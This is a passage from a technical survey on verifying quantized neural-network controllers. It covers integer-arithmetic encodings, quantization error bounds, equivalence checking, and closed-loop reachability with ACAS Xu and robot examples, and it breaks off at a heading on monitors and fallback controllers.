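Most changes happen near decision boundaries, so that is the best place to look for them. Rane selected the 200 training images on which the original network had the smallest gap between its top two scores, and ran every converted network on them. At least one answer changed in each of the 46 converted networks that had changed 0.5% or more of their answers on the full test sets, and no answers changed in the 35 networks that had changed none on the full sets. A random selection of 200 inputs missed some of the 46. Kiselev uses a similar check to choose the smallest bit width that keeps both the accuracy loss and the share of changed answers within set limits. On a small digit classifier, this cut the share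 of changed answers from 0.94% to 0.22%. Both methods take little computation and are worth using, but they prove nothing about inputs they don't test.

*CEG4N* (2022) quantizes a network and tries to prove that its answers stay the same. An optimizer picks the smallest bit width for each layer that keeps the original answers on a list of inputs. A verifier then checks whether the two networks give the same answers for all permitted inputs. If it finds a counterexample, that input goes on the list and the optimizer runs again. If the loop ends with a proof, any property of the original network that depends only on which answer it gives also holds for the quantized one.

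CoMPAQt, a system by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, allows the small network to disagree with the original sometimes and detects at run time when that could happen. Before deployment, an optimizer computes a threshold for each class, which is the largest gap at which the quantized network could choose that class while the original chooses another. In service, the device runs the 8-bit network first. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the original network must agree, so the device uses the answer. Otherwise it tries more precise versions, at 12 or 16 bits, and runs the original if no version's gap exceeds its threshold. The result matches the original network's classification for every input.

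Across the tests, this was 3.8 times more efficient than running the original every time. In the ACAS Xu simulations it was 6.25 times more efficient, and every path was identical to the original's. The thresholds are conservative. At 8 bits they confirmed only 55% of test inputs on average, although the 8-bit networks agreed with the originals on 97% to 99.8%. Much of the computation therefore comes from re-running inputs on which the two networks already agreed.

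The estimated amount of computation is an average, based on the number of bits in each multiplication. An embedded controller has to be ready for the worst case, in which the device runs all four versions. By the same estimate, that takes 1.8 times as much computation as running the original alone. Storing all four versions takes 68 bits per weight instead of 32. CoMPAQt therefore suits a battery-powered device with memory to spare better than a microcontroller with a full flash memory and a fixed deadline. Its analysis also assumes that the program adds up the products and biases in floating point, so an integer-only program would need a new analysis. Because CoMPAQt's answers match the original network's, they include its mistakes.

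A second version of CoMPAQt avoids high precision by running several separately trained low-precision networks and returning the first answer that clears its threshold. That answer is certain to match the floating-point version of the network that produced it, but that network may not be the original one. If no answer clears its threshold, the device marks the result as unconfirmed, and a vehicle could then switch to a fallback controller.

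Kushner and colleagues propose raising the precision inside the calculation. Their program computes the leading digits of each number first and computes more only if a comparison is still undecided, since a ReLU's comparison depends only on whether a sum is positive. In one image classifier, the first block of digits settled 92.3% of 8.9 million comparisons. Some of the rest needed more than a thousand blocks, mostly because the two values were exactly equal. This makes the running time hard to predict, and the software is slow without special hardware, which the researchers are still developing.

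## Proving properties of the quantized network

If a microcontroller has room for only the quantized network, engineers need a proof about that version, and they can get one in two ways. They can describe the integer arithmetic to a solver, including the rounding, and have it check the property directly. They can also prove a slightly stricter property of the real-valued network, then show that quantization changes the output by less than the added margin.

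### Describing integer arithmetic to a solver

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows what the solver needs. With 4 fractional bits, every number is a whole count of sixteenths. The inputs become integers X1 and X2 between −16 and 16, and the weights of neuron 1 become 11 and −6. A product of two such numbers counts 256ths, so the bias of two sixteenths becomes 32:

S1 = 11·X1 − 6·X2 + 32

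H1 = max(0, ⌊S1 / 16⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down, which a processor does by shifting the number four bits to the right. Neuron 2 works the same way with weights −5 and 13. The output, in 256ths, is 10·H1 + 8·H2, and the limit of 0.75 becomes 192. The largest output is 190, at X1 = 16 and X2 = −16, which is two units below the limit, so the property holds.

A bit-vector SMT solver represents each number as a row of bits and each operation as a logic circuit. It combines these into one true-or-false formula for the network and searches for bits that violate the property. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made this search faster by first computing the range of every value. S1 lies between −240 and 304, so 10 bits can hold it. H1 never exceeds 19, so the solver can ignore the clamp at the top of the integer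 range. Most of the gain came from removing such unreachable cases. The solver settled 318 of 391 test problems with all the improvements, but only 88 without removing unreachable cases.

Integer programming has no shift operation, so it needs another description of rounding. Mistry and colleagues use two inequalities. If η is the exact quotient S1/16 and ζ is a whole number, they require

η − c ≤ ζ ≤ η

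where the constant c is at least 15/16 but less than 1. At X1 = 16 and X2 = −15, S1 is 298 and η is 18.625, and 18 is the only whole number that fits. Clamping then adds yes-or-no variables like those for ReLU.

Setting c = 0.5 would make the verification unsound because no whole number would fit at this input. The solver would treat the input as impossible and could report a proof without having considered it. For a network with B-bit numbers, Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ everywhere. That works for 8 bits, but at 16 bits it differs from 1 by only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and integer-programming solvers typically tolerate errors of about 10⁻⁶. The solver could then accept a value one step too low and raise a false alarm. Choosing c separately for each shift avoids this.

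### Matching the code's arithmetic

A direct proof is reliable only if it models the code's arithmetic accurately, including how it rounds. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the output is ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2) and must be at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745. With 6 fractional bits and rounding down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output drops to 2.6875, which violates the property. (The paper prints 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) Rounding to the nearest value gives inputs of 48/64 and 32/64 and an output of 2.75, so the property holds.

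The number of roundings also affects the result. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines fixed-point arithmetic so that every addition and multiplication rounds, but most integer code adds a neuron's products in a wide register and rounds once. If two products are each worth 0.6 of a step, rounding each one down gives a total of 0, while rounding their sum down gives 1.

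The two encodings also treat overflow differently. Bit-vectors wrap around as machine registers do, but wrapping is hard to express in an integer program, so Mistry and colleagues assume that the code clamps values that are too large. If the code wraps instead, their proof does not apply.

Finally, the network rounds the sensor readings. In another example from Mistry and colleagues, an input lies between 2.09375 and 3, and the output must be at least 2.09375. The real-valued network meets this limit. With 4 fractional bits, however, 2.09375 (33.5 sixteenths) rounds down to 33 sixteenths, and the smallest output becomes 2.0625. A reading just inside the permitted range can therefore reach the network as a value just outside it. Engineers should widen the set of inputs they verify by the most that rounding can move a reading.

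### Network sizes and running times

The table shows what the two encodings achieved. A problem is one property of one network.

| Source | Networks | Encoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | Digit classifier, 52,650 parameters, 6 bits | Bit-vectors | 318 of 391 problems settled, median 5 seconds |
| Mistry and colleagues | The same classifier and a similar one for clothing images | Integer programming | All 800 problems settled within 180 seconds each |
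| Mistry and colleagues | Four digit classifiers with up to about 270,000 parameters, 8 bits | Integer programming, 8 threads | All 315 problems settled within an hour each |
| Mistry and colleagues | 45 ACAS Xu networks, 8 bits, four properties | Integer programming, 8 threads | 20 timeouts |
| Mistry and colleagues | The same ACAS Xu problems | Bit-vectors | 5 timeouts |

Integer programming was much faster on the classifiers. On ACAS Xu it was 13 times as fast on average when it finished, but it timed out four times as often. The timeouts may occur because the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, while a robustness property covers a small box around one image. Network size does not explain them, since an ACAS Xu network has only a quarter as many parameters as the classifier with 52,650. For a controller, it makes sense to run both encodings.

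Another way to verify a small controller is to run it on every possible input, as Jia and Rinard did. With 8-bit inputs, Property 3, the head-on case, covers only tens of thousands of input combinations, which would take a fraction of a second to check at their speed of about 2.2 million runs a second. A 64-core machine would cover the whole 8-bit input space in about two hours. The ACAS Xu networks in the table had only 4 fractional bits. If their inputs were scaled to a range about one unit wide, as is usual for these networks, there were about 1.4 million input combinations, which would take less than a second to run.

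Testing every input requires no solver and no model of rounding, because the integer code itself can be run. But 8-bit inputs are coarse. One step of distance is about 240 feet, so the 300-foot range in property 3 covers only one or two distance values. With finer resolution or more inputs, a solver is necessary again.

### Is the quantized problem harder?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. It contains every problem in NP, the class that includes verification of real-valued ReLU networks. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, which would make verifying quantized networks harder in general than verifying real-valued ones.

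The proof starts from logic puzzles that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a". Checking such a claim means finding the right b for each value of a. The construction stores all the cases in one number, with one bit for each value of a. One part of the network outputs the constant 01, which lists the two values of a, and another outputs the list of choices for b, which the network's input determines. The property then compares the two lists bit by bit. The choice 10 differs from 01 in both places, so the claim is true. For the claim "there is one b that differs from every a", b must be the same in both cases, so its list can only be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both places, so the claim is false.

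With k "for every" variables, the lists need 2ᵏ bits, so forty variables would need numbers about a trillion bits long, although the problem statement can write that length in 41 binary digits. The difficulty comes from the length of these numbers. In an 8-bit network, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, so deciding whether one exists remains in NP. The proof also needs properties that perform logic on every bit of a number, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than ordinary safety properties use.

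The theorem therefore has little bearing on 8-bit controllers. A more practical difficulty is the shape of the activation function. Verifiers work by bounding or splitting the two straight pieces of a real-valued ReLU. Rounding turns the ReLU into a staircase with up to 256 steps at 8 bits, which makes methods based on straight lines much less efficient.

### Proving it with a margin

The margin route verifies the real-valued network, where current tools are strongest. Suppose a tool proves that the real-valued network's output y satisfies y ≤ 0.75 − ε for every allowed input. If the quantized output never differs from y by more than ε, then the quantized output is at most 0.75. The number ε is a *quantization error bound*.

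The two-neuron network never exceeds 0.72, so its margin is 0.03. Quantizing to 4 fractional bits changes the weights of neuron 1 by 0.0125 and 0.025 and its bias by 0.025. The inputs are at most 1 in absolute value, so the sum z1 changes by at most 0.0625. Both weights of neuron 2 change by 0.0125, so z2 changes by at most 0.025. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the same limits apply to h1 and h2.

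The output weight 0.6 becomes 0.625, while 0.5 stays exact. The error in 0.6·h1 has two parts: the error in h1 times 0.6, and the error in the weight times the largest quantized h1, which is 1.1875. Altogether the output changes by at most

0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.025 × 1.1875 + 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.080

This is more than the margin of 0.03, so the proof fails even though the property holds. The table shows the same calculation for other precisions.

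| Fractional bits | Error bound | 0.72 plus the bound | Proof of y ≤ 0.75 | Actual largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.800 | Fails | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.755 | Fails | 0.705 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.740 | Succeeds | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.725 | Succeeds | 0.721 |

These bounds cover only the rounding of weights and biases. At 8 bits, rounding the two hidden values to the nearest step adds about 0.002 to the bound, and rounding them down adds about 0.004. The proof still succeeds in both cases.

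A tighter error bound alone would not complete the 4-bit proof, because the two networks differ by as much as 0.033, which is still more than the margin. That difference occurs at x1 = x2 = 1, where the real-valued output is only 0.49, far below the limit. The margin is smallest at (1, −1), where the difference is 0.022. A single error bound for all inputs combines the largest error with the smallest margin, even though they occur at different inputs. Splitting the inputs at x2 = 0 solves this. When x2 is below zero, the output is at most 0.72 and the difference at most 0.028, which add up to 0.748. When x2 is above zero, the output is at most 0.55 and the difference at most 0.033. Both sums are below 0.75, so the 4-bit network passes.

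### Following the difference through the layers

The error bound can be automated by computing each network's output range and subtracting, but the result is loose because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the example, the real-valued output lies between 0 and 0.72 and the 4-bit output between 0 and 0.742, so the bound on their difference is 0.742.

*QEBVerif* instead follows the difference itself from layer to layer, as the hand calculation did. In each layer it computes

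Δz = W̃·Δh + ΔW·h + Δb ± half a step

where Δ marks the difference between the quantized and the real-valued quantity, W̃ holds the rounded weights, and the last term covers the rounding of the new hidden values. It then works out what the activation functions do to the difference. A real-valued neuron can be always active, always inactive or either. A quantized neuron can also reach the clamp at the top of its range, which gives six patterns instead of three and 18 combinations in all. A more precise *symbolic* version keeps each difference as a formula in the inputs, so that opposing errors can cancel.

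Earlier differential tools, such as ReluDiff, handled networks with only the weights rounded. Rounding the activations as well can increase the error, which in a small example in *QEBVerif* rose from a maximum of 0.044 to 0.067.

*QEBVerif* tested its symbolic version on an ACAS Xu network, using boxes around five input points. Each 8-bit input could move up to r steps in either direction, where 256 steps cover about the whole range of an input. The tool tried to prove error bounds from 0.05 to 0.4, giving 25 tasks per box size. With 8-bit weights it proved 24 of them at r = 3, 8 at r = 13 and 5 at r = 26, in about one to two seconds each. With 4-bit weights it proved none at any size, while plain subtraction proved 15 at r = 3. The symbolic formulas add a rounding error at every neuron, and at 4 bits these errors add up to more than the range 4-bit numbers can represent.

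When this analysis fails, the tool encodes both networks in one integer program and searches for an input on which they differ by ε or more. The method is therefore complete, given enough time. Across ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, the symbolic analysis alone produced proofs for 60% of tasks, and the full procedure resolved 89% within an hour per task.

On ACAS Xu, running both networks on every grid point would have been at least as good as differential analysis. The r = 3 box contains 7⁵ = 16,807 grid points, which both networks could process in about 15 milliseconds at Jia and Rinard's speed. The r = 26 box, with about 418 million points, would take around six minutes and give the exact largest error. Differential analysis is useful for networks with more inputs or finer input grids.

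### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* describes a set of values as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If e1 and e2 stand for the two inputs of the example, the weighted sum of neuron 1 is 0.1 + 0.7·e1 − 0.4·e2. Neuron 2 uses the same unknowns, so the analysis can rule out both neurons reaching their maximum at the same time. Weighted sums are exact in this form, and each approximated activation adds a new unknown. The calculation is very fast because the set keeps this simple form.

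*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends the method to quantized networks. It encloses rounding and clamping together in one strip between two parallel lines, which adds one unknown per neuron instead of the two needed to treat them separately. A *constrained* version also records facts that the strip does not capture, such as that the output is never negative. It solves a small optimization problem for each bound, and if that takes more than two seconds, it uses the plain bound, which is looser but still valid.

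They compared both versions with the symbolic analysis of *QEBVerif* on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The widths below are averages over the five scores.

| Input radius r | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | Symbolic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 in 94 ms | 8.5 in 422 ms |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 in 170 ms | 14.9 in 485 ms |
| 13 | 175 | 112 in 413 ms | 74 in 611 ms |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 in 691 ms | 435 in 660 ms |

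At the two smallest radii, the constrained version's bounds were about 70% to 85% narrower than the symbolic bounds and took 65% to 80% less time to compute. From r = 13 upwards, the symbolic bounds were narrower. The plain version ran in about 2 milliseconds, nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic analysis. The gain at small radii came mostly from the 6-bit networks. At r = 6, the constrained bound was 5.1 and the symbolic bound 34.3 with 6 bits, while with 10 bits they were 3.7 and 2.8.

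All these boxes surround a single input point, so the percentages may not hold around other points. *QEBVerif*'s own tests at 8 bits and r = 6 gave an average width of 0.16 for the winning score of one network. Debbas and colleagues ran the same tool with the same settings and measured an average width of 7.6 across all five scores of their ten networks.

Another weakness of their method is that it analyses the two networks separately and subtracts at the end, so it would report a difference even between identical networks. At r = 19, the zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so they reflected the size of the input box and hardly depended on precision. Debbas and colleagues mention an alternative, differential zonotopes, which track the relationship between two networks directly. Combining these with their treatment of rounding looks like the most promising next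 step.

### Margins in the ACAS Xu networks

Whether an error bound is good enough depends on the margin. *Quantification of Neural Networks on Fixed-Point Architectures with Formal Guarantees* (Ben Khalifa, 2026) presents margins that Bachiri measured with the verifier Marabou on nine ACAS Xu networks. The margins are in scaled output units, in which the 1,500 limit of property 1 is about 4.

Property 1 had a margin of about 4.0 on every network. Properties 3 and 4 had margins between 0.001 and 0.006 on the six networks that satisfied them. An error bound of 0.05, the tightest that *QEBVerif* attempted, would be small enough to preserve property 1 but is at least eight times the margins of properties 3 and 4. Properties 3 and 4 also compare two scores, and quantization can change both, so the error in each score must stay within half the margin.

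The analysis would have to split the inputs into much smaller boxes or use more bits. Property 1 has a generous margin but also needs splitting, because it allows any angle and heading and the bounds become very loose on large boxes. For properties 3 and 4, the direct route is more practical on these networks.

Some margins were even smaller. The smallest, for property 6 on one network, was 0.000001, a hundredth of the 0.0001 numerical tolerance in the 2026 verification contest. Engineers should confirm a margin this small with exact arithmetic before deriving a number format from it.

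### Checking that two networks are equivalent

An error bound is one form of *equivalence checking*, which compares two networks without reference to a safety property. Soltanalian separates the claims people make when they say a low-precision network can replace another. The strongest is that the two networks' outputs are nearly the same, and a weaker one is that they make the same decisions. A separate claim is that the low-precision network is at least as accurate as the other against a common target.

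These claims carry different properties over to the quantized network. If the two ACAS Xu networks always give the same advisory, property 3 carries over without any margin, because it concerns only which advisory the network selects. Property 1 does not carry over, because it limits the value of a score, and the networks' scores can differ even when their advisories are the same. An error bound carries over both properties if the margins are large enough, but equal accuracy is not enough to carry over either.

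By Kiselev's inequality, an error bound also guarantees equal decisions, but only where the gap between the best two scores is more than twice the bound. The gap shrinks to zero near a decision boundary, so no quantized network with any error can match the original everywhere. Identical decisions can therefore be proved over a large region only if the region contains no boundary or the boundary falls between two grid points. Even then, the quantized network repeats the original's mistakes, as it does with CoMPAQt.

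### Choosing the precision from the bound

A proven error bound can also be used to choose how many bits each layer gets, and Lohar and colleagues published a method for this in 2023. In the two-neuron example, using the same precision everywhere requires at least 6 fractional bits per constant, or 42 in total for the five constants in the hidden layer and two in the output layer. Using 5 fractional bits in the hidden layer and 7 in the output layer reduces the total to 39, with an error bound of 0.0294, just inside the margin.

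Ben Khalifa describes a tool, developed with Matthieu Martel, that solves this problem for larger networks. The user sets the maximum output error. The tool then works out the range of every value and writes a rule for each neuron that gives the number of fractional bits its weights and inputs need for a given output accuracy. Because all the unknowns are whole numbers, a general-purpose solver can quickly find the combination that uses the fewest bits. For one ACAS Xu network, the tool took less than two seconds to write and solve the rules, and about 1.5 seconds more to generate fixed-point code.

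The rule is fast but conservative, because it assumes that all input errors are as large as possible and add up in the same direction. For a layer with 50 inputs and a largest weight near 1, it requires at least six more fractional bits on the inputs than on the output. An ACAS Xu network has six such layers, so the requirement would grow by 36 bits from the last layer to the first. The margins for the network's properties require another 8 to 20 bits of accuracy at the output, so the total would not fit into a 32-bit number. Tighter error bounds, from differential analysis for example, would reduce the number of bits required.

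The guarantee assumes that no calculation overflows, so it depends on correct ranges for every value. It also bounds only how far the fixed-point code can deviate from the real-valued network. If that network violates a property, the fixed-point code can stay within that bound and violate the property too.

### Statistical certificates

For networks too large for any of these methods, researchers have settled for probabilistic guarantees. *SimCert* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network and its compressed version give similar outputs. It is designed for both quantization and pruning, and it accounts for how much the values vary, whereas a worst-case analysis assumes that every error reaches its maximum.

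The probability refers to inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If the two networks agree closely on a million random inputs from that distribution, it follows with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about three in a million. A controller that runs once a second could still disagree about once every 93 hours. These disagreements may also occur in unusual flights, because dangerous encounters are rare in any realistic distribution and successive inputs during one encounter are closely related. A probabilistic certificate can help engineers choose between compressed versions of a network, but it cannot show that a property holds for every input, as a proof under DO-333 would.

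## The whole control loop and fallback controllers

The proofs described so far cover a single run of the network. In use, a controller runs at least once a second, and each command changes the readings for the next run. A network can therefore satisfy its property for every input and still steer a vehicle into danger.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot drives towards a wall. Once a second, a formula that stands in for a neural network turns the distance p to the wall into a speed:

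v(p) = 10 − 100/(p + 10)

With distances in metres, the natural property is that the robot never travels farther in one second than the distance it has left, or v(p) ≤ p. This holds for every p ≥ 0 because the distance left after one second, p − v(p) = p²/(p + 10), is never negative. A robot that starts 50 metres from the wall is still 2.7 metres away after seven seconds.

If each reading arrives one second late, the robot hits the wall in the seventh second, even though the formula has not changed and the property still holds for every input. At the start of that second, the robot is 4.0 metres from the wall and moving at 5.1 metres per second, a suitable speed for the 10.4 metres it had left a second earlier.

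*Closed-loop verification* analyses the network together with the vehicle. It needs a model of how the vehicle moves, limits on sensor error and delay, and a time horizon, the period the proof covers. The result depends on all of these, so a proof that assumes instant readings does not apply to the late ones in this example.

### Following the reachable states forward

Let x be the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let g be the function that gives the state one step later with the network in control. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible states and computes a second set that contains g(x) for every x in the first. It then repeats this from each new set, once per step. If no set overlaps the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for that number of steps.

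The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler sets that are slightly too large. The method stays sound, but the excess carries over into the next step. The table shows this for the robot starting between 50 and 60 metres away with no delay. The last column comes from computing the ranges of distance and speed separately and then subtracting.

| Time | Exact range of distances (m) | Range from separate intervals (m) |
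|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 41.7 to 51.4 | 41.4 to 51.7 |
| 3 s | 25.9 to 34.9 | 24.9 to 35.9 |
| 5 s | 12.2 to 19.9 | 9.7 to 22.5 |
| 7 s | 2.7 to 7.5 | −3.6 to 15.4 |

The separate calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, although the robot is slowest when it is closest to the wall. As a result, after seven steps the calculation cannot rule out a collision that is actually impossible.

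Bounding the network and the vehicle model as a single expression reduces this problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier for single runs. The user writes the vehicle model and the network as one chain of elementary operations, and the tool propagates linear bounds through all of it, so the two appearances of p can partly cancel. Besides ReLUs, the tool handles the sines and products in vehicle models by enclosing a sine curve between straight lines and a product of two variables between planes. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the starting set by branch and bound.

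### Searching backward from the unsafe states

The search can also run backward, from the unsafe states to the states that lead to them. Suppose the robot's actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.25 metres per second. It can then hit the wall within one second only if it starts less than 1.7 metres away. For two seconds the limit is 5.5 metres, and for three seconds it is 11.0. A robot that starts 6 metres away would therefore pass a two-second check but not a three-second one. If the error always pushes the robot forward, it eventually hits the wall however far away it starts.

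The set of states from which failure is possible within the horizon is the *backward reachable tube*. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute it for controllers that work from imperfect state estimates. They define l(x) as a function that is zero or negative exactly when x is a failure state, such as the distance to an obstacle. V(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the worst possible errors and disturbances can produce between time t and the horizon T. A state is in the tube if V is zero or less at the start. V solves

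min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

where H is the rate of change of V along the vehicle's motion under the worst errors and disturbances.

H is hard to compute exactly when the controller is a neural network. The researchers therefore use a verifier to bound the commands that the network could issue for any estimate within the error limit, and then assume the worst one. The result is sound, but it can classify safe states as unsafe. They applied the framework to an aircraft that taxis using a camera and to a rover with a neural controller. The usual method for solving such equations stores V on a grid of states, so it suits vehicles described by a few variables.

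### Unsafe encounters in the ACAS Xu networks

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied backward search to the 45 ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance under 500 feet when vertical separation is already lost.

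The search has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, heading, the two speeds, the last advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing.
2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is exact, because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is constant.
3. Round the earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the points where the network issues the advisory that leads to the cell.
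4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, the cell is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

The search covers a system that rounds its inputs, so the researchers replayed each collision it found with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

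It usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the system advises a slow aircraft to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that collision statistics can hide such cases, because a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause some new ones.

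A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. The researchers suspect that this jump caused the collision. A property about single runs of the network on a box of inputs would be unlikely to reveal the fault, which lies in how the advice changes between two runs.

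Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search at finding collisions. In runs of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulated encounters of this second type, the fastest aircraft to suffer a collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

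The researchers could prove safety only under narrower conditions. When the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system avoids collision at any intruder speed from 0 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the system was still unsafe.

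That proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that close at 2,400 feet per second can pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks, so the proof leaves out some head-on encounters. The researchers say they could cover continuous time by enlarging the sets.

The paper's title attributes the failures to compression, but Bak and Tran did not run the original tables through the same search. In the slow-aircraft case, the network advises a turn as soon as it can, so a more faithful copy of the table might fail too. They suggest a longer range or an extra "do not turn" advisory for that case, either of which would change the system's requirements.

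They also recommend rounding the inputs in the real system, so that it behaves like a large lookup table and the proof applies to it directly. The search only needs to run the network, so running the target's integer code would give a closed-loop proof for the deployed network.

### Guarantees with no time limit

A vehicle may operate for hours, so verifying its behaviour step by step is impractical. Engineers can instead look for a function of the state whose behaviour over one step guarantees safety or stability over all later steps.

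A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a vehicle settles at a target state x*, such as the centre of a lane. It must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other state, and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

V decreases at every step until the vehicle reaches the target. For the robot with no delay or error, V(p) = p works. The target is the wall, and each step lowers V by 10p/(p + 10).

A *barrier function* B proves that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. It must satisfy

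B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state, B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, and B(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0.

The last condition ensures that a vehicle that starts on the safe side stays there. Many methods use a stricter version, B(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x) with γ between 0 and 1, which limits how fast the vehicle may approach the boundary. For the robot, B(p) = p satisfies the basic condition because p²/(p + 10) is never negative. In continuous time, the rate of change of V or B replaces the comparison between steps.

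These conditions are inequalities over a set of states, so a verifier can check them like any other property. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the vehicle model and V into one function and use α,β-CROWN to prove the sign of V(g(x)) − V(x). V is often a second neural network. For continuous-time systems, the tool also bounds the slope of V.

The tool works on boxes of states, but a vehicle that starts in a corner of a box may leave it at the next step, and nothing is proved outside the box. The guarantee needs a region that the vehicle cannot leave, such as all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some limit ρ. The tutorial therefore changes the property to "either V(x) > ρ, or V decreases", which the tool can check over a box that surrounds the region. A check that V decreases over the whole box would often fail even when a valid region exists.

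The target state causes another problem, because V cannot decrease there and a strict inequality fails. The tutorial's sample code allows a tolerance:

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

This guarantees that V shrinks to about 10⁻⁵, where the tolerance cancels the required decrease. The proof shows that the vehicle gets very close to the target, which is enough for most controllers, but not that it reaches the target.

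Finding V or B is often harder than checking it. The tutorial describes ways to train the controller and its certificate together, for instance by adding the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. As with single-run properties, the certificate covers the real-valued network.

### Infinite-time guarantees for finite precision

The robot's barrier function has no margin, so at the wall the speed must be exactly zero, and any rounding error that makes it slightly positive causes a collision. If the robot can only move forward, braking earlier does not help, because repeated small errors still push it into the wall. Teuber and colleagues therefore check whether a safe set of commands remains safe when sensing, calculation and motors all have bounded errors.

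They describe this as a game. One player, the Demon, chooses the commands and tries to keep the system safe. The other, the Angel, chooses the errors and how the surroundings behave. The control strategy is robust if, for every safe state and every sensor error, some command keeps the system safe whatever error affects that command. The robot that only moves forward fails this test, but it passes if it can also back away.

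The network must meet a stricter condition, because it always issues one particular command. For the robot, that command must satisfy

p − (v(p + e₁) + e₂) ≥ 0

for every distance p, every sensor error e₁ and every speed error e₂ within the limits. The original formula fails. Lowering every speed by 0.5 lets both errors reach 0.25. In the worst case, at the wall with both errors at their maximum, the robot ends the step 0.006 metres away from it. Without errors, it settles about half a metre from the wall.

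Because each safe state leads to another safe state, the guarantee has no time limit. The remaining task is to write fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within the speed error of 0.25. Daisy, a program that selects number formats and bounds the rounding error, used at most 17 bits per number. The code took 30 clock cycles on a field-programmable gate array, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

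Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to an adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead, and to two networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice. The table compares the time to verify each network with and without errors.

| Network | Without errors | With errors | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 31 to 32 |
| Cruise control, three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 29 to 32 |
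| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 if uniform |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 if uniform |

In the first case, the check exposed a flaw in an earlier safety proof. That proof assumed the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate, so it did not hold if braking fell even slightly short of that. The researchers rewrote the rules for safe commands and proved them again. The two collision-avoidance networks belong to a set of nine that is unsafe as a whole, and the proofs cover only these two.

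The number formats are much wider than the 8 bits that a microcontroller can process efficiently. The first cruise-control network could have an error of 1.0 in its acceleration, yet Daisy still gave it almost 32 bits, probably in part because its analysis allows for the worst rounding at every step, like the bit-allocation rule in the previous section. The closed-loop proof needs only a limit on the output error, so a tighter quantization error bound from another tool could replace Daisy's. Until someone shows this for a realistic network, the method can't provide infinite-time guarantees for 8-bit controllers. It also starts from a proven model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and someone has to establish that the model is accurate.

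### Monitors and fallback controllers

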